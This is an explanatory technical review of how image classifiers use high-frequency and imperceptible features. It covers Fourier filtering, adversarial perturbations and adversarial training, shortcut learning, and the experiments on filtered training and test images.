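# High-Frequency and Imperceptible Predictive Features in Image Models

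## Spatial frequency, adversarial perturbations and shortcuts

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "truck". Engineers train it on labelled examples, which strengthens its reliance on any pixel pattern that helps it get the labels right, including patterns a person wouldn't think to use. A predictive feature is any function of the image that correlates with the correct label across the data. Examples include floppy ears, wheels, and some fine patterns of brightness that people barely notice or don't notice at all.

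Researchers found these patterns in two ways. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made networks misclassify photographs by adding a hardly perceptible change. In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) filtered fine detail out of small photographs while keeping the objects easy to recognise. Networks trained on the originals did clearly worse on the filtered copies. Many programs that try to tell AI-generated pictures from photographs now use similar fine traces. Researchers still disagree about whether a classifier that uses such signals is making a mistake or using good information that people lack.

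Studies in this area often use two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet contains over a million larger pictures from the web, and most studies use its set of 1,000 classes.

### An image as a sum of waves

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white. Spatial frequency is how fast those numbers change across the image. Edges and fine grain are high-frequency, while broad areas of tone are low-frequency. The Fourier transform makes this exact by rewriting the grid as a sum of waves.

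Take a row of four pixels with the values 100, 104, 100, 104. It is the sum of a constant row, 102, 102, 102, 102, and an alternating row, −2, +2, −2, +2. For a row of $N$ pixels $x[0], \dots, x[N-1]$ the transform gives the strength of the wave that completes $k$ cycles across the row:

$$F[k] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[n]\, e^{-2\pi i k n / N}$$

The exponential is shorthand for a cosine and a sine wave. The four pixels give $F[0] = 204$ (the constant), $F[2] = -4$ (the alternation, the fastest change a row of four pixels can hold) and zero for the other two frequencies. Squaring these values gives the power, or energy, at each frequency. The constant has an energy of 41,616 and the alternation has 16, about one part in 2,600 of the total.

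Filtering means deleting some of the waves and adding the rest back together. Low-pass filtering removes every frequency above a cut-off and here leaves 102, 102, 102, 102, a flat grey. High-pass filtering removes every frequency below the cut-off and leaves −2, +2, −2, +2. Screens can't show negative brightness, so displaying a high-pass image requires shifting it to a middle grey and usually magnifying the contrast. Printed examples therefore tend to look much more vivid than the filter's output.

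A full picture can be broken down the same way, into waves running in every direction, with their strengths recorded in a two-dimensional grid that by convention has low frequencies at the centre. Studies differ in the shape of the region they keep from that grid. Jo and Bengio kept a disc, with a radius of 11 on CIFAR-10, which retains roughly 37% of the components, and 4.25 on a set of street-number photographs, which retains about 6%. They judged the objects and digits still recognisable. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, kept a square of width $B$. A cut-off from one study therefore cannot be applied to another without conversion.

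### Where photographs keep their energy, and what people can see

Photographs hold most of their energy at low frequencies, which is why so much high-frequency content can be removed without harming the objects. The power of a component at frequency $f$ falls roughly as $1/f^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ near 2. *The Shape of Events* (2026) measured 2.46 on ImageNet, with an almost perfect fit to the power law. At that slope, a tenfold rise in frequency cuts the power by a factor of nearly 300. Vision scientists often report amplitude, the square root of power, so their slopes are half as large. *Nature in motion* gives a typical range of 0.8 to 1.6 for natural scenes and an average of about 1.2, which corresponds to a power slope of about 2.4, close to the ImageNet figure. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) shows that the spectrum of CIFAR-10 has the same general shape,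 even though its images are small.

One limit of human sight is how fine a detail it can resolve. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, moved a display towards and away from 18 observers and found an average limit of 94 pixels per degree of visual angle (47 light-dark cycles per degree) for black-and-white patterns at the centre of gaze. Some individuals reached 120 pixels per degree. The limit is partly optical, because the eye scatters light, focuses it imperfectly and diffracts it at the pupil, and partly neural, because the light receptors and the cells that pool their signals have a finite spacing.

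Detail can also be too faint to see. Contrast sensitivity measures how little contrast a person needs to notice a pattern, and it peaks at middle frequencies. Galinska, Pogodzinski and Lenssen (2026) use this in *CSFlow* to improve image generators, and they point out that people miss very coarse, low-frequency gradients as well as very fine texture.

Both limits depend on the viewing conditions. Galinska and colleagues assume pixels 0.0114 cm wide seen from 50 cm, or about 77 pixels per degree. At that resolution, an average observer could see single-pixel stripes in full black and white. The observer would not see the stripes with pixel values 100 and 104, because they differ by only 4 levels in 255 and detail this close to the resolution limit is visible only at high contrast. Enlarging the picture or increasing its contrast makes them visible. Below, a signal is imperceptible when people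 do not notice it under stated conditions of contrast, size and viewing time.

### Adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a small, bounded change to an image, computed to change a model's output. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the change that most increased the network's error. They also reported that the same change transferred, meaning it fooled a different network trained on a different subset of the data. This suggests that what the perturbation acts on is not just an accident of one network's training.

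Changes this small can matter because an image contains so many numbers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed this for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If there are $n$ inputs, the weights have average magnitude $m$, and each input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by $\epsilon m n$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. With an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and a change of one brightness level in 255, the output shifts by about 5.9, though each input moves by only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way, and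 they changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, with a perturbation no larger than the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

The size limit is part of the definition. The commonest one, written $\ell_\infty$, caps the change to every pixel separately: under a limit of 8/255 a pixel of value 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. Another, $\ell_2$, caps the square root of the summed squared changes, so that a few pixels may move a lot if the others stay put. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, call the set of permitted changes $S$. Their attack, projected gradient descent, has three steps:

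1. Start from the original image plus a random change inside the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss (the measure of the model's error) with respect to every pixel, and move each pixel a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull any pixel that has gone past the limit back to the limit, then return to step 2 until the chosen number of rounds is complete.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the pulling back, $\alpha$ for the step size, $\theta$ for the model's weights and $y$ for the correct label:

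$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

The name speaks of descent because raising the loss is the same as descending its negative.

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Instead of minimising the average loss on the training images, it minimises the average of the worst loss the attack can find near each one:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

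In practice, the network trains on perturbed copies of the images instead of the originals. Mądry and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, using seven attack steps of 2 levels each and a limit of 8 levels. Their network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% of images under a 20-step attack. The same architecture with ordinary training classified 95.2% of clean images correctly.

Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under a stronger set of four attacks, while the best ordinary model reached 99.5% on clean images. Much of that gap could come from differences in design, so comparisons within a single architecture are more informative. In those, the average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10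 and 8.5 on ImageNet. We would expect such a loss if ordinary training uses predictive signals that a small perturbation can reverse, and adversarial training has to do without them. But the loss doesn't prove this, because resisting attack is also a harder task. Mądry and colleagues found that networks too small for it could fail to learn anything useful.

### In-distribution tests and shortcuts

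Both clean accuracy figures are from in-distribution tests, where the test images come from the same source as the training images, usually through a random split of one collection. An out-of-distribution test uses images from a different source or images that have been systematically altered. The difference matters because several quite different rules can do equally well on an in-distribution test.

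In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned the objects' locations rather than their shapes. A network that counted white pixels would also have done well on the first test, because the moons were smaller.

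"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on in-distribution tests but fails on out-of-distribution tests, where the intended rule would succeed. One real-world example is a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image, and combined that with how common pneumonia was at that hospital. It did poorly on scans from other hospitals.

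The definition depends on the word "intended", and Geirhos and colleagues grant that this is in the eye of the beholder. Calling a feature a shortcut therefore requires saying which shifts the task is meant to cover. Geirhos and colleagues list high-frequency patterns almost invisible to people among the shortcut features that deep learning has revealed. By their own definition, though, a faint pattern that kept predicting the label under every shift that mattered would not be a shortcut.

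### High-frequency, imperceptible, non-robust

Discussions of this subject often confuse three properties. A signal is high-frequency if it lies at the high end of the spatial spectrum, imperceptible if people don't notice it under given viewing conditions, and non-robust if it predicts the label but a small adversarial perturbation can destroy or reverse that correlation. The formal definition of non-robustness belongs with the experiments that introduced it. Suppose each signal in the table marks one class of otherwise plain grey images, the viewer sits at the screen described above, and an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 levels.

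| Signal | High-frequency | Imperceptible | Non-robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel stripes, 0 and 255, seen from 50 cm | yes | no | no |
| The same stripes seen from 1 m | yes | yes | no |
| Single-pixel stripes, 100 and 104 | yes | yes | yes |
| Flat grey of 106 against flat grey of 100 | no | no | yes |
| Brightening by 4 levels across the whole image | no | yes | yes |

At one metre the black and white stripes come to about 153 pixels per degree, which is beyond the resolution limit of the best observer in the study by Ashraf and colleagues, so they merge into even grey. The attacker still cannot remove them, because changing each pixel by at most 8 levels only reduces the difference between neighbouring stripes from 255 to 239. The two flat greys, by contrast, differ only at the lowest spatial frequency, and anyone can tell them apart side by side, but 8 levels are more than enough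 to turn each into the other.

Trained networks show the same separation. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) attacked ImageNet classifiers with perturbations restricted to the lowest frequencies, about 18% of the components in one main setting. These fooled the leading defended models from a 2017 competition about as often as undefended models. When pixel changes were limited to 16 levels, the low-frequency perturbations were plainly visible, though the objects stayed recognisable, while unrestricted perturbations were not plainly visible. A cap on pixel changes is therefore a poor measure of what people notice. The paper supports the point about visibility with example pictures rather than a controlled viewing test, but the pattern fits what contrast sensitivity would predict.

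A feature can be a shortcut even if people can see it and small perturbations cannot hide it. Yin and colleagues mention an artificial version of the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST in which the position of one added pixel reveals the class. If that pixel is bright, a viewer who knows where to look can see it, and a perturbation of 8 levels cannot hide it. A network that relies on the pixel still fails when the pixel is removed.

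## Training and testing classifiers on filtered images

A researcher can filter a classifier's training images, its test images, or both. Filtering both sets shows whether the remaining frequencies carry enough information to predict the label. Filtering only the test images shows whether a network trained on unfiltered images relies on the frequencies the filter removed. Filtering only the training images shows whether a rule learned from part of the spectrum still works on unfiltered images. The results can differ widely, even for the same filter.

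Jo and Bengio ran all three tests on CIFAR-10. They made one low-pass copy of the dataset, with the disc of radius 11, and one copy with a random mask that deleted each frequency component with probability 0.1. They used the same random mask for every picture, so every picture in that copy lacks the same frequencies, about a tenth of the spectrum. Then they trained a 200-layer residual network (ResNet), a standard type of image classifier, on each version and on all of them together. The table gives the percentage of test images each network got wrong.

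| Training images | Ordinary test images | Low-pass test images | Randomly masked test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.22 | 23.37 | 11.26 |
| Low-pass | 6.35 | 7.07 | 17.09 |
| Randomly masked | 6.47 | 34.19 | 5.90 |
| All three together | 5.37 | 7.25 | 6.30 |

The network trained on low-pass images misclassified 7.07% of the low-pass test images, less than two percentage points worse than the ordinary network did on ordinary images. Deleting about 63% of the frequency components therefore removed little that a network needs. But the ordinary network misclassified 23.37% of the same low-pass images.

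### Filtering both the training and the test images

Yin and colleagues used much harsher filters on ImageNet images. Networks trained and tested on images low-passed until only blobs of colour remained still reached over 30% accuracy. Networks trained and tested on high-passed images that look almost blank reached over 50%. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would score 0.1%, so both low and high frequencies carry a lot of information about the label.

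These two figures don't show which end of the spectrum is more predictive, because the filters removed different amounts. Yin and colleagues also found that accuracy falls much faster as a filter removes low frequencies than as it removes high ones. A milder low-pass filter, which kept a square of 45 by 45 components, about 4% of the grid for a 224-pixel picture, cut ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 70.8%. A milder high-pass filter, which removed one row and one column of the grid, less than 1% of it, cut accuracy to 75.0%.

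The 50% result shows that the high band contains predictive information, but not that an ordinary network uses it or that the information is unfamiliar to people. A high-pass picture keeps the outlines of objects as well as the grain, but so faintly that Yin and colleagues had to rescale each picture to a standard contrast before readers could see anything in it.

Most filtering studies use photographs of objects. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied images where texture matters more than outline, including microscope images of bowel tissue, fabrics, patches of ground, and a mix of real and AI-generated pictures. They used the discrete cosine transform, which is similar to the Fourier transform but uses only cosines, and grouped its components into diagonals from lowest to highest frequency. They deleted progressively more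 diagonals, retraining a 50-layer ResNet from scratch after each deletion.

Deleting the lowest frequencies raised accuracy on all four of these datasets, by up to 10%. Accuracy on the tissue images rose from 84% to 88%. The gain on CIFAR-10 was only 0.6 points, compared with a 0.3-point spread between repeated runs. Deleting high or middle frequencies made little difference.

The deletions that helped were small. On fabrics, the best network used images without the 17 lowest diagonals, or 153 of the 50,176 frequency components in each colour channel. Şirin and colleagues' "higher frequencies" are therefore nearly the whole spectrum, so their result is little evidence about fine grain in particular. They attribute the deleted part to background effects such as shading and the camera. In another experiment, they trained on photographs with four kinds of background and tested on a fifth. Deleting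 the lowest frequencies improved accuracy by 8% in one case and 4% in another. These results weaken the common assumption that low frequencies are the reliable part of an image.

In *Plug, Play, and Fortify* (2026), an 18-layer ResNet had to distinguish closely related categories in images of 518 by 518 pixels. Light blurring improved its accuracy and heavy blurring made it collapse, while high-pass filtering lowered it only gradually. This would be expected if similar categories differ mostly in fine detail. However, the experiment matched the low-pass and high-pass filters by the size of their kernels (the small grids of weights that do the filtering), not by how much of the image they removed.

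### Filtering only the test images

In Jo and Bengio's experiments, the low-pass filter raised the ordinary network's error from 5.22% to 23.37% on CIFAR-10. The rise was smaller on SVHN, a dataset of street-number photographs, where error went from 1.88% to 8.31%. Their abstract cites a gap of up to 28%, which comes from networks trained on randomly masked images. Those networks did well on randomly masked test images and very badly on low-pass ones. For networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the largest gap was 18 to 20 points. Increasing the depth from 92 layers to 200 only narrowed the ordinary network's gap from 20.2 points to 18.2 and left the 28-point gap unchanged.

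A drop like this can have two causes. The network may have relied on the deleted frequencies, or the filtered images may be out-of-distribution for a network trained on ordinary ones, even when a person finds them clear. Removing a random tenth of the spectrum more than doubled the ordinary network's error, while a network trained on such images classified them almost without difficulty. This suggests that unfamiliarity accounts for part of the drop. Training on all three versions shrank the largest gap to 1.9 points. Jo and Bengio doubted that this had taught the network more abstract concepts. They compared it to adversarial training, which protects a network against the perturbations it was trained on but not against all others.

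They had also picked their cut-offs by eye. In *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021) instead divided the spectrum into rings, each with an equal share of the components' summed magnitudes. (They call the magnitude "energy", though energy usually means its square.) They deleted one ring at a time from the test images, always keeping the average brightness. They used five rings for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and ten for a face dataset and a version of ImageNet with nine animal classes.

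The results depended heavily on the dataset. The third and fourth of the five rings mattered most on CIFAR-10, and the second and third on SVHN. For the larger images in ImageNet and the face dataset, the lower rings tended to matter more. Three families of network produced similarly shaped curves, and depth had little effect. Abello and colleagues concluded that the evidence for a high-frequency bias was not clear-cut in either direction, and that "mid-frequency" would be a better name for what they saw.

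They also divided each fall in accuracy by the mean squared change in the pixels that caused it. The middle and high rings had the highest ratios on every dataset, which would make them attractive to an attacker who can change the pixels only slightly. This is partly because the outer rings contain many weak components, which count for very little when squared, so the divisor shrinks quickly towards the high frequencies. On ImageNet and the faces, the ratio was high in the outer rings because the pixel change fell faster than the loss of accuracy.

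Şirin and colleagues also took ordinarily trained networks and deleted components from the test images one diagonal at a time. The lowest diagonal alone contributed 28% of accuracy on patches of ground and 24% on tissue. Yet networks retrained without the lowest frequencies did better on both datasets. So a network can depend most on a band even when it would do better if trained without it, and filtering only the test images can't reveal this.

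*High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) includes eight CIFAR-10 images on which a network seems to rely on what people cannot see. The team split each image into low- and high-frequency parts at a radius of 12. An 18-layer ResNet correctly labelled the original and the high-frequency part but mislabelled the low-frequency part, which looks almost identical to the original to a person. The team chose these eight images. In a 2020 blog post with the same title, Haohan Wang wrote that about 600 images behave this way, which is 6% of the 10,000 test images if they all come from the test set.

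About 180 pictures would pass this test by luck if the low-pass filter made the network fail on an extra 18% of test images, as it did for Jo and Bengio's network, and if the network guessed at random among ten classes on the high-pass versions. Six hundred is well above that rough estimate, so the effect is probably real, but it concerns a small minority of pictures. Wang claims only that training gives networks no incentive to use low frequencies alone, not that networks tend to pick up high frequencies.

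Wang and colleagues show formally that if people see the same object in a picture and its low-pass version, but a network classifies the two differently, then low-pass filtering is itself a change that fools the network. The network cannot be both accurate and robust on that picture if the permitted change is larger than the distance between the two versions. Deleting all frequencies beyond a radius of 12 may change the pixels more than the usual limits on adversarial perturbations allow, so the result may not apply under those limits.

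The same team filtered the test images of an object detector, a network that finds objects and draws a box around each. Its average precision was 35.6% on ordinary images, 27.5% on the low-frequency part (a radius of 128) and 10.7% on the high-frequency part. In 1,684 of the 5,000 images, it recognised some objects better from the low-frequency part alone, and the team could not see why.

Newer and much larger models also lose accuracy without fine detail. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test images given to a large version of OpenCLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The benchmark contains distorted pictures, silhouettes and sketches in 16 classes, which people had also labelled after seeing each for 200 milliseconds. Blurring cut the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as the average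 human score. It also made the model's mistakes more like people's. Error consistency is 0 when two observers err on the same pictures only as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they always err on the same pictures. Blurring raised the model's error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people.

Wolff and colleagues chose the blur level that gave the best agreement on the benchmark itself, which would normally make the result suspect. But a filter built from measurements of human contrast sensitivity at the 200-millisecond viewing time gave almost the same agreement, 0.365. The simplest explanation is that the model's six-point advantage came from detail that people could not perceive in that time.

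### Filtering only the training images

Networks trained on low-pass filtered images also classify ordinary images well. In Jo and Bengio's experiments, networks trained on low-pass CIFAR-10 images had an error rate of 6.35% on ordinary images, lower than their 7.07% on low-pass ones. On SVHN, the corresponding error rates were 3.56% and 4.90%.

Wang and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on either the low-frequency or the high-frequency part of the CIFAR-10 images, rescaled to the standard pixel range, and then tested it on ordinary images. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

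| Cut-off radius | Trained on the low-frequency part | Trained on the high-frequency part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 71.5 | 9.2 |
| 12 | 75.2 | 10.0 |
| 16 | 77.1 | 12.8 |

The same type of network trained on ordinary images scored 85.6%. A disc of radius 4 holds about 5% of the frequency components. A network trained on only those components scored 62%, and one trained on the other 95% scored 20%. At radii of 8 and 12, the high-pass networks did no better on ordinary images than guessing among the ten classes, which scores 10%. All eight networks still labelled at least 93.8% of their own training images correctly.

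This result doesn't contradict the 50% accuracy that Yin and colleagues reached on high-pass ImageNet pictures. They trained and tested their networks on high-pass pictures, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks were trained on high-pass pictures and tested on complete ones.

The row of pixels 100, 104, 100, 104 from the previous section shows why that is so hard. High-pass filtering turns it into −2, +2, −2, +2, and stretching this to the full range from 0 to 255 makes the pattern about 64 times stronger. The test image contains the pattern at its original strength, on top of a grey level of 102 that never appeared in training. The network has not been trained to find such a faint version of its signal among large areas of light and dark. After low-pass training, the test images differ much less from the training images, because restoring the fine detail changes each pixel only a little.

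The 9% therefore does not show that the high band lacks information. Wang and colleagues do not report accuracy on high-pass test images, so it is also unclear how much those CIFAR-10 networks had learned about the high band. A network can reach 98% on its training images by memorising them. Wang and colleagues used the comparison to support a conjecture about why networks learn low frequencies early in training, but the support is weak because rescaling and distance from the original both favour the low-pass networks.

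Even the low-pass results vary considerably between laboratories. With a filter radius of 11, Jo and Bengio's networks were about one percentage point less accurate on ordinary images than normally trained networks. With a radius of 12, Wang and colleagues' network was about ten points less accurate. The two teams used different networks, training schedules and scaling, and either result alone would be misleading about how much the missing detail matters.

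### What the filter does to the pixels

Filtering removes frequencies but also adds artefacts. For example, if a row of eight pixels with a sharp edge, 0, 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100, 100, is reduced to its average and its slowest wave, it becomes roughly 25, −10, −10, 25, 75, 110, 110, 75. The values overshoot on both sides of the edge, and keeping more waves turns the overshoot into a series of ripples, known as ringing. A sharp cut-off causes ringing in every picture with edges, whereas ordinary photographs contain much less of it. A gradual filter, such as the Gaussian blur used by Wolff and colleagues, avoids it.

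A program that saves the filtered picture may clip the −10s to 0. The clipped row is no longer the sum of an average and one wave, so clipping has put back some of the high frequencies that the filter removed.

The Fourier transform can cause a similar problem. The frequency components of a real-valued image come in mirrored pairs, and if a mask deletes only one member of a pair, the inverse transform returns complex numbers. Wang and colleagues discard the imaginary part, which then leaves the wave at half strength instead of deleting it. Their circular mask splits pairs only if its centre is slightly off the zero frequency, but a mask that picks components at random will split many.

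Whether a frequency counts as high depends on image size. An image 32 pixels wide can contain at most 16 light-dark cycles across its width, and one 224 pixels wide can contain 112. The low-pass filter that kept 45 by 45 components on ImageNet let through up to 22 cycles, more than a CIFAR-10 image can contain. The finest detail in CIFAR-10 would therefore count as low-frequency on ImageNet, so a finding about "high frequencies" on one dataset may not hold on the other.

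Researchers routinely resize images before training, which acts as a low-pass filter. Wolff and colleagues found that shrinking their test pictures to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarging them again cut OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78% to 75%. When Şirin and colleagues shrank the pictures of ground from 224 pixels to 112 and then 56, the contribution of the lowest diagonal grew from 28% to 41% and then 47%.

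A deleted frequency band can be filled with the same band from another image, so that no hole is left in the spectrum. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind with an 18-layer ResNet and photographs from the STL10 dataset. Training on either half of the spectrum gave high accuracy on the training images, but networks given only the true high frequencies generalised poorly to validation images, while those given the true low frequencies did better. This is a harder test of the high band than that of Yin and colleagues, whose networks received only the high frequencies. Here the faint true detail is mixed with another image's much stronger areas of light and dark, and that image often belongs to a different class.

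## Searching for the few frequencies a classifier relies on

Low-pass and high-pass filters remove the same frequencies from every picture. A network might recognise zebras from one part of the spectrum and ships from another, which a single cut-off would hide. Researchers at the University of Twente have therefore searched, class by class, for a small set of frequencies that is enough on its own for a network to recognise the class. They call such a set a frequency shortcut. This is looser than the general definition of a shortcut, because a frequency shortcut doesn't have to fail on new kinds of data.

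### Artificial images with a planted signal

Shunxin Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, started with artificial pictures so that they knew which frequencies marked each class. (A different Wang, Haohan, led the CIFAR-10 study in the previous section.) They divided the spectrum of a 32 by 32 picture into four bands, from B1 (lowest) to B4 (highest), and built four datasets, each singling out a different band. The table shows the one for B4.

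| Class | Bands present | Extra signal |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | B1, B2, B3 | a fixed pattern of eight frequencies, absent from the other classes |
| C1 | B1, B2, B3 | none |
| C2 | all four | none |
| C3 | B4 only | none |

Shunxin Wang and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on each dataset and tracked its performance on each class over the first 500 training steps. In all four datasets the network generally learned C3 first and C0 next, even when C3 contained only the highest frequencies. Earlier work on regression, where a network predicts numbers instead of labels, had found that networks learn low frequencies first. They concluded that a classifier starts with whichever frequencies separate the classes most easily, low or high.

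However, when C3 contains only B4, a network could identify it by the absence of broad light and dark areas, without using the fine detail. A test in the supplement fits this reading. Shunxin Wang and colleagues took networks trained on the dataset that singles out B3 and deleted the two lowest bands from the test images. Networks of three architectures then mislabelled an extra 26% to 32% of the C2 images as C3. So networks learn the most distinctive class first, but the experiment doesn't establish that they recognise it by its high frequencies.

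### Ranking frequencies by the loss their removal causes

Real photographs have no planted signal, so the team needed a way to compare the spectra of classes. Let $E_c(u,v)$ be the average strength of frequency $(u,v)$ over all images of class $c$. The score of class $c$ at that frequency is

$$ADCS^{c}(u,v) = \sum_{c' \neq c} \mathrm{sign}\left(E_{c}(u,v) - E_{c'}(u,v)\right)$$

With ten classes, a score of 9 means the class is stronger at that frequency than all nine others, and −9 means it is weaker than all of them. The score only counts classes, so a tiny difference affects it as much as a large one.

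On ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, zebras scored high at middle and high frequencies. Hummingbirds scored low across almost the whole spectrum, although the supplement describes them as strong at many high frequencies. Shunxin Wang and colleagues tested an 18-layer ResNet on low-pass and high-pass images during its first 1,200 training steps. The network's "zebra" labels were right more often than its other labels, and it found a larger share of the hummingbirds than of other classes. The hummingbird result is hard to interpret, because filtering weakens every image and could make many of them resemble a class with a weak spectrum. Wang and colleagues warn against using the score to predict directly which class a network will learn first.

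To find out what a trained network uses, they ranked the frequencies for each class:

1. Delete one frequency from all colour channels of the class's images and measure how much the network's loss rises.
2. Repeat this for every frequency and rank the frequencies by the rise.
3. Keep the top 5%, which the team calls the dominant frequency map of the class.
4. Filter the test images of all ten classes so that only those frequencies remain, and run the network on them.

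They then compared the true positive rate, the share of the class's own images that the network labels correctly, with the false positive rate, the share of other images to which it wrongly gives that label. If both are high on the filtered images, the few remaining frequencies push the network towards that class whatever the picture shows, and the team counts this as a frequency shortcut. The table gives some of the results in percent.

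| Network and class | True positives, ordinary images | True positives, filtered | False positives, ordinary images | False positives, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer ResNet, zebra | 96 | 80 | 0.2 | 11.8 |
| 18-layer ResNet, container ship | 94 | 54 | 1.3 | 18.9 |
| 18-layer ResNet, airliner | 96 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| VGG16, container ship | 96 | 70 | 1.3 | 42.0 |
| 18-layer ResNet trained with stylised images, Siamese cat | 96 | 98 | 1.1 | 54.7 |

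People can see several of these signals, such as the stripes that serve as the zebra shortcut. The network confidently labelled a person in zebra-print clothes as a zebra, and blending that picture with one of a horse raised its confidence further. The Siamese cat shortcut is mostly low-frequency and corresponds to a shape. It appeared when the team trained the network with stylised images, which replace an object's texture but keep its outline. Emphasising shape in the training data therefore replaced one shortcut with another.

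Other ways of varying the training images had mixed effects. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each picture, lowered the filtered true positive rate for zebras from 80% to 16% but raised the rate for container ships from 54% to 88%. AutoAugment, which applies automatically chosen alterations, lowered the rate to 26% for zebras and 18% for container ships, but also lowered average accuracy on ordinary images from 92% to 86%. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that many such methods add frequency shortcuts, so some of their gains on new data are illusory. It proposes disturbing overused frequencies during training.

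Shunxin Wang and colleagues also claim that shortcuts transfer between architectures. They filtered images with the maps of the ResNet trained on stylised images and gave the results to a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The transformer recognised 92% of the container ships, which shows that a transformer can recognise ships from 5% of the spectrum. But the ResNet recognised only 6% of them from the same frequencies, so it had no such shortcut that could transfer.

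Their out-of-distribution test has a similar problem. They collected paintings, sketches, sculptures and other renditions of ten related classes, pairing zebras with horses and container ships with fishing vessels. The ResNet's average accuracy fell from 92% to 37%, and it labelled only 2 of the 70 horses "zebra". The team attributes the horse result to a reliance on stripes, but a horse isn't a zebra, so not labelling it one is hardly a mistake. The fishing vessels are better evidence that a shortcut can inflate a network's accuracy, because they share texture with container ships and five of the six networks classified them with above-average accuracy.

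### A coarse-to-fine search on ImageNet

Ranking frequencies one at a time is slow, and it can miss signals that several frequencies carry jointly. If two frequencies provide the same clue, deleting either one costs the network little. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, therefore tested random groups of frequencies, first in large blocks and then in smaller ones. On the 224-pixel images of the full 1,000-class ImageNet, the search works as follows:

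1. Cut the spectrum into blocks of 56 by 56 components, including overlapping blocks so that the borders matter less.
2. Pick 60% of the blocks at random to make a mask, and repeat until there are 500 masks.
3. Filter a sample of training images with each mask, run the network on them, and record the loss for every class.
4. For each class, keep the masks with the lowest loss.
5. Draw new masks from inside the surviving ones, using smaller blocks, and score them the same way. The block widths are 28, 14, 8, 4 and finally 2.
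6. After the sixth stage, take the best mask for each class as its dominant frequency map.

Each stage keeps 60% of what the previous one kept, so the final map holds $0.6^6$, or about 5%, of the spectrum. The search scores 5,500 masks in total. One run on an 18-layer ResNet took 220 hours on a single graphics processor. The older method would have needed about 8,500 hours, which the team estimated by scaling its ImageNet-10 timings in proportion to the number of classes. Much of the speedup comes from measuring the loss for many classes in parallel.

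The new search also succeeded on more classes. On ImageNet-10, it found sets of about 5% of the frequencies that were enough for the ResNet to recognise at least 60% of the images in each of six classes, while the older method found such sets for two. For oxen, the true positive rate was 90% with the new search and 2% with the older method, though both used the same type of network and a similar number of frequencies. A class may therefore have a shortcut even if the older method doesn't find one.

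On the full ImageNet, the team counted how many of the 1,000 classes each network could recognise from the class's own map. The table shows how many classes had a true positive rate above each threshold, for the final maps and for the larger maps at the end of the third stage.

| Network | 5% of frequencies, above 10% | 5% of frequencies, above 50% | 5% of frequencies, above 90% | 22% of frequencies, above 50% |
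|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer ResNet | 343 | 22 | 1 | 642 |
| 50-layer ResNet | 421 | 33 | 1 | 782 |
| Vision transformer | 520 | 54 | 1 | 820 |
| Compact convolutional transformer | 781 | 142 | 3 | 890 |

Strong shortcuts are rare when images keep only 5% of the spectrum. The counts are high at 22%, but Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio note that those images look almost the same as the originals, apart from some filtering artefacts. The high counts are therefore weak evidence of shortcuts.

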